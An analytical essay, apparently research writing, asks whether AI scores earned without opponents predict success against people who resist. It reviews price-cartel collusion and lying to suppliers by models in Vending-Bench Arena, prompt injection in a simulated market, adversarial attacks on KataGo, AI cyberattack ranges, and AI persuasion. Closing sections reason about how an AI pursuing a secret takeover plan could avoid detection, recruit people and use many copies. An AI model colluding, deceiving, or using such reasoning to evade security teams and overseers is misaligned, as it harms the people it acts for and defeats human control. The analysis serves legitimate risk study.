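The 22% doesn't measure the effect of opposition alone, because three machines at one location also have to share customers. That would reduce their earnings even if nobody changed a price in response to anyone else. Opus 5.5 may have lost less because it competed well, or because it earned less to begin with. Its refusal to collude also complicates the comparison. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every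 time.

An earlier pair of models provides better evidence that playing alone and competing require different skills. Claude Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 alone and GPT-5.5 only $7,524, a gap well outside Andon's margins of error. Yet GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said that GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had a strong incentive to publicize this result, and it could be luck if there were only a few games. If it holds up, the score for running a machine alone ranked these two models in the wrong order for a competitive market.

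### A simulated company and a market of agents

A simulation can be very hard without rivals like these. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which researchers at Princeton University ask an agent to run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, using 34 tools and a database. It has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and complaints.

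Only three models ended with more money than they started with, and most went bankrupt. A simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly all the models. The simulated competitors mainly raise customers' expectations of quality from time to time, apparently regardless of what the agent does. The success of the fixed rules fits that reading, because a rival who studied such rules could learn to exploit them.

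Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft Research released in late 2025, is a simulated market where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for orders. The researchers also had some sellers try to manipulate the buyers, using tactics such as invented awards, fake claims of popularity and prompt injection (planting text meant to override an agent's instructions).

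Claude Sonnet 4 was unaffected by the manipulation, while prompt injection led some weaker models, including GPT-4o, to send their payments to the dishonest sellers. Buyers also tended to accept the first reasonable offer instead of comparing several, which favored businesses that answered quickly. All these models are now old, and the sellers' tactics were prepared in advance. A seller who studied one buyer, as Anthropic's staff studied Claudius, would be a harder test.

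### How strong the opponents were

The tests differ in who could work against the agent, whether those opponents adapted, and how much they cared about the outcome.

| Test | Possible opponents | Did they adapt to the agent? | Their stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, office | Anthropic staff | Yes, with new tricks when old ones stopped working | Amusement and free snacks |
| Project Vend, newsroom | Reporters | Yes | Free goods and a story |
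| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated suppliers and customers | Only within a negotiation | None |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Rival AI agents | Yes, within a day in one case | A simulated bank balance |
| CEO-Bench | Simulated competitors | Apparently not | None |
| Magentic Marketplace | AI sellers | Hardly, since their tactics were prepared | Simulated payments |
| Bottleneck Labs' trial | Email providers and recipients | They blocked or complained | Real, but small |

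A sceptic could reasonably dismiss much of this as play. The agents in the Arena knew that they were in a simulation, and Andon's researchers accept that the benchmark yields individual observations more than firm comparisons between models. The simulated management received complaints but never acted on them. In a real city, the authorities could intervene against a price cartel, and a shopkeeper whose water sales fell to zero might make a deal with the landlord. People whose livelihoods were at risk would also try harder than an employee who wants a free tungsten cube.

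Weak opponents were enough to change the results. A few reporters with no special training ruined a business that used the same setup as Anthropic's office shop. In the Arena, one rival wiped out Opus 5's water sales by charging a cent less. These cases suggest that an agent's profits among friendly customers are a poor estimate of its profits among hostile ones. We can't tell from them how much worse it would do against determined people, because none of these tests varied the strength of the opposition while keeping everything else the same.

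The Arena could be adapted to do that. Andon could run a model against two rivals with fixed prices, then against two that change their prices in response, keeping the location and number of customers the same. The difference between the model's two balances would measure how much the rivals' reactions cost it, apart from the cost of having rivals nearby.

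## What a score without opponents says about a plan that others resist

An AI's score on paid work shows how often it succeeds when nobody is choosing tasks to make it fail. People who wanted to stop a plan would choose exactly those tasks. The argument that such a score is weak evidence about a contested plan runs as follows:

1. The tasks in a paid-work test come from a source that does not react to the agent. The client who wanted a new engagement ring wrote the brief before any AI had seen it, and the brief stays the same whatever the AI does.
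2. An opponent looks for situations in which the agent fails, and can bring some of them about.
3. An opponent who has found such a situation can use it again until somebody corrects the flaw.

If all this is true, an agent can have a high average score and still lose most of its encounters with an opponent.

### What an opponent can do with a 5% failure rate

Suppose an agent always succeeds in 95% of situations and always fails in the other 5%. On randomly chosen situations, it succeeds 95% of the time. An opponent who tries 20 situations, without any idea of which might work, finds at least one failure with a probability of

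1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The opponent can then stop searching and repeat what worked. The agent succeeds in the tenth encounter only if the opponent hasn't found a way to make it fail in any of the first ten, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Adding up these probabilities over 100 encounters gives about 19 expected successes, compared with 95 when the situations are random.

| Situations in which the agent fails | Chance that an opponent finds one in 20 tries | Successes in 100 random encounters | Successes in 100 encounters with the opponent |
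|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 95 | 19 |
| 1% | 18% | 99 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.9 | 95 |

Reliability helps, but failures must fall by a factor of 50 for an agent facing an opponent to match the 95 successes that the first agent has without one.

Correcting flaws quickly also helps. The first agent averages 19 successes before the opponent finds a flaw. If somebody corrects each flaw after the opponent has used it r times, the agent's success rate is 19 / (19 + r). That is 95% if the opponent uses each flaw only once, but 50% if the opponent uses it 19 times. A company can correct its AI between encounters, but an AI pursuing a secret plan would have to notice and correct its flaws without the company's help.

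The example assumes that the agent consistently fails in particular situations. If it instead had a 5% chance of failing in every situation, the opponent would gain nothing by repeating one, and the agent would still succeed 95% of the time. Real agents seem to fail in both ways. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash failed some tasks every time and others only sometimes, so an opponent would have plenty of failures to reuse.

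The blind search is also a simplification. A customer who knows that a shop's AI tends to please people will ask for a discount long before trying 20 random tricks. But an opponent can't create every situation, and some of an agent's failures may occur only in situations that no opponent can create.

### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public.

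Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

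The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. A simple restriction on when KataGo could pass stopped this trick, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected program, which revealed a more serious flaw. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The table shows how the second adversary did against the original KataGo at different amounts of look-ahead.

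| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by enough to be a practical defence.

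The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. KataGo beats amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. Elo ratings, which GDPval-AA and the Remote Labor Index both use, give each player a single number, so they cannot represent this loop.

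### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting fewer than one in a thousand of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 steps per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different form of the same attack when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

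*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after another year of practice games, as well as two others. For the second defence, KataGo and its adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the flaw. They then trained a new adversary against each defence. These results are for programs searching 65,536 steps per move.

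| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

Extra training did help, since the original KataGo had lost 82% of its games even with 15 times as much search. It also made each program very good at beating the adversaries it had already met. But the new adversaries won with variations on the ring that look almost the same to a person and that people can easily teach a novice to counter. The adversary that won 42% of its games needed only about a quarter of the computing power used to train its opponent.

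One adversary also found an unrelated flaw that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but it did much worse when KataGo searched further.

The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that variants of the ring attack still beat all three defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest training on a much wider range of attacks, or letting a program keep learning while its opponents search for flaws. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that enough training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit. The evidence therefore shows that a program with great average skill can still defend poorly, but it doesn't rule out a good defence.

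Go should be one of the easier places to build such a defence. A player can do only a few things on each turn, and a Go program spends its entire training playing against an opponent. An AI office assistant gets much more varied requests and may have had little practice with people trying to trick it.

The attackers also had advantages that many real opponents would lack. They could play as many games as they liked against a KataGo that never changed, while people resisting an AI's plan might get only one chance. But the company that built the AI could practice against copies of it and inspect its weights. A language model can also do things that KataGo can't, such as keep notes on a suspicious customer. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's office shop, could keep such notes, but customers still found new ways to trick it.

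### The missing defenders in cyber tests

Like tests of paid work, METR's time horizons barely measure how AI performs against opponents. Exploitation by others is one of METR's 16 messiness features, but it hardly occurs in METR's tasks. The gap is more surprising in tests of hacking, because real targets usually have someone trying to keep intruders out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, calculates time horizons for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it estimated that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI cautioned that its evidence does not show how well the models would perform against defended company systems.

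AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. In a further round of testing, by May, it completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

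AISI warns that its ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders or defensive tools. The ranges also don't penalize a model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but does not claim that it could attack well-defended ones. AISI repeated the warning in a later comparison with open-weight models.

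On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
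| Route to the goal that AISI planted on purpose | Yes | No |
| Automated protection on the computers | No | Yes |
| People or AI responding to the intrusion | No | No |
| Result | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts by May | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run |

Zero Energy is a much harder target, and its automated protection can react to an intruder, but nobody investigates alarms, changes the defences or disconnects a computer during the attack. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

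A security team would have had time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. Suppose a team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. GPT-6.2 Astra would then complete a median-length run unnoticed about 20% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra about 1% of the time. The 10% is invented, and a real team could be much better or worse. But a range without defenders gives the slower model no disadvantage. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which may refer to a single run. At that speed, the chance of remaining unnoticed would be about 59%.

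AISI describes its results as a floor for what the two models can do, because they could do better with more money, better software or human guidance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both statements can be true, since the models may be better at breaking in than AISI measured and still be easy to catch.

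AISI says it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. It has also let models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own cloud systems, with the same detection and defences as the real ones. AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing. This is useful to defenders, but finding a weakness is a much smaller task than completing an attack while a team tries to stop it.

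### AI against expert human persuaders

A plan that people oppose may depend on changing their minds. There is much better evidence about how AI compares with people at persuasion than about how it copes with a security team. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first three, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points compared with a control group that had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

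| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. AI was also better at persuading people who started out opposed, changing the minds of 48% of them, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of humans.

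In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Between the first and second experiments, 43 of the debaters had eight hours with a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement could easily have been luck, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

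KataGo's opponents had gained far more from studying it, but they only had to make KataGo fail, whereas the debaters had to become more persuasive. Each participant talked to either the AI or a human, so no debater could point out a false claim by the AI or answer its best argument.

The AI seems to owe its lead to the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. An opponent arguing against it could therefore remove much of its advantage by insisting on equal time. Participants were also bad at recognizing inaccurate claims, which persuaded them about as much as accurate ones. An opponent who checked the facts for them might change that, though the study did not test it.

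The effects also faded within five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the humans' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared. A plan that needs one vote or one payment could still succeed, but one that needs people's support for a year would give opponents time to win people back, unless the AI kept talking to them.

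### The abilities that confer power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a probability to each premise of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power. One premise, as reproduced in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), is that AI systems will outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world" to those who do them very well. The examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military or political strategy.

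Tests of paid work include little of this. The shares in the table come from Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study of 43 AI benchmarks.

| Ability | Coverage in tests of paid work | Do other people normally resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Little original research; agents' papers failed expert review in two live trials | Rarely, though rivals may get there first |
| Engineering | Much programming, but architecture and engineering make up 0.7% of tasks | Rarely |
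| Strategy | Management makes up 1.4% of tasks | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | GDPval excludes communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes contact with clients | Often |

Hacking could give an AI money, secrets and more computers to run on, though this version of the premise doesn't list it as an example. It belongs with strategy and persuasion because other people usually try to prevent it. So the tests best cover the kind of power that meets the least resistance, and even within that kind they mostly cover programming.

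GDPval compares an AI with experienced professionals, while Carlsmith's premise requires it to beat the best humans, though only at some set of powerful tasks. The 2023 review replaces this premise with a looser claim that some AI systems will perform many important tasks at or above human level. GDPval is good evidence for this claim but much weaker evidence for Carlsmith's.

A low score on paid work doesn't guarantee safety either, because an AI can be a poor office worker and still be dangerous at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, yet it succeeded in every completed run on the hacking test Zero Energy.

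### Whether general ability is enough

An AI that gets better at everything should also get better at dealing with opponents, and there is good evidence that this happens to some extent. KataGo lost fewer games when it searched further, and the Astra models broke into a hardened network that an older model had failed to break into on every attempt.

The improvement may be uneven, however. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate cyber skills. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, the skill most relevant to active defenders. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect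 these results if breaking in and staying hidden were partly separate skills. The Vending-Bench Arena provides similar evidence from business, because GPT-5.5 beat a model there that earned more when playing alone.

Opponents will improve too, because they can use the same AI. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article, describes officials exploring the use of frontier models to defend public-sector systems. An AI's chances of success depend on how much better it is than people with AI tools, and a test without opponents measures only the AI's ability.

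### Whether anyone would notice or be able to stop it

People can oppose a plan only once they notice it, so a short, secret plan might be over before anyone tried a countermeasure. Many targets are also poorly defended. Haigh notes that the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many real ones, so a model that could not get past a capable security team might still find many organizations without one. In 2026, AI agents under test reached the systems of real organizations in several incidents. At AISI, security monitoring flagged a test agent's activity, and staff began to review it within minutes.

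A plan is harder to keep secret when it needs people's help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that some people are harder to persuade than others, so every attempt to recruit someone risks revealing part of the plan. If an AI approached 20 people and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. This is the same as the opponent's chance of finding a flaw in 20 tries. The paper adds that an AI might be able to reduce this risk. It could, for example, tell each person only a harmless-looking part of the plan.

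The argument from opposition is therefore weakest for a brief attack on a neglected target and much stronger for a plan that takes months, needs many people and threatens someone who can fight back. The plans that worry people most, such as taking lasting control of a country, are mostly of this kind, although they could begin with brief attacks on neglected targets.

### Whether many copies would make up for the flaws

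An AI can run many copies of itself, and one success may be all it needs. Claude Mythos Preview's first success rate on The Last Ones was three in ten. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But the rate was measured on a network where alarms had no consequences. On a defended network, the first failure could alert the security team and make the target harder for the other nine copies.

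Copies also share their flaws, so an opponent who finds a situation in which one of 100 copies always fails can use it to make all 100 fail. If each copy instead had an independent 5% chance of failing, they would practically never all fail together. The Go experiments suggest that different programs may share flaws too. Without any further training, the adversary for KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs built by other teams. Those win rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should never beat either program. Human experts also used its trick to beat several other programs.

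Copies could still help by trying different approaches, sharing what they learn and warning one another about tricks. The Go programs could do none of this, so a group of language-model agents may stop falling for the same trick sooner than the Go results suggest.

The argument from opposition can also favor a large group of copies, which could search for the mistakes that security teams, officials or voters make and repeat whatever worked. On Zero Energy, the AI did the searching, and it needed to find only one way into a network that never changed. An AI has this advantage when it tries to steal something once, but loses it when it tries to keep control of something for years, because everyone who wants control back can then search for the AI's flaws.
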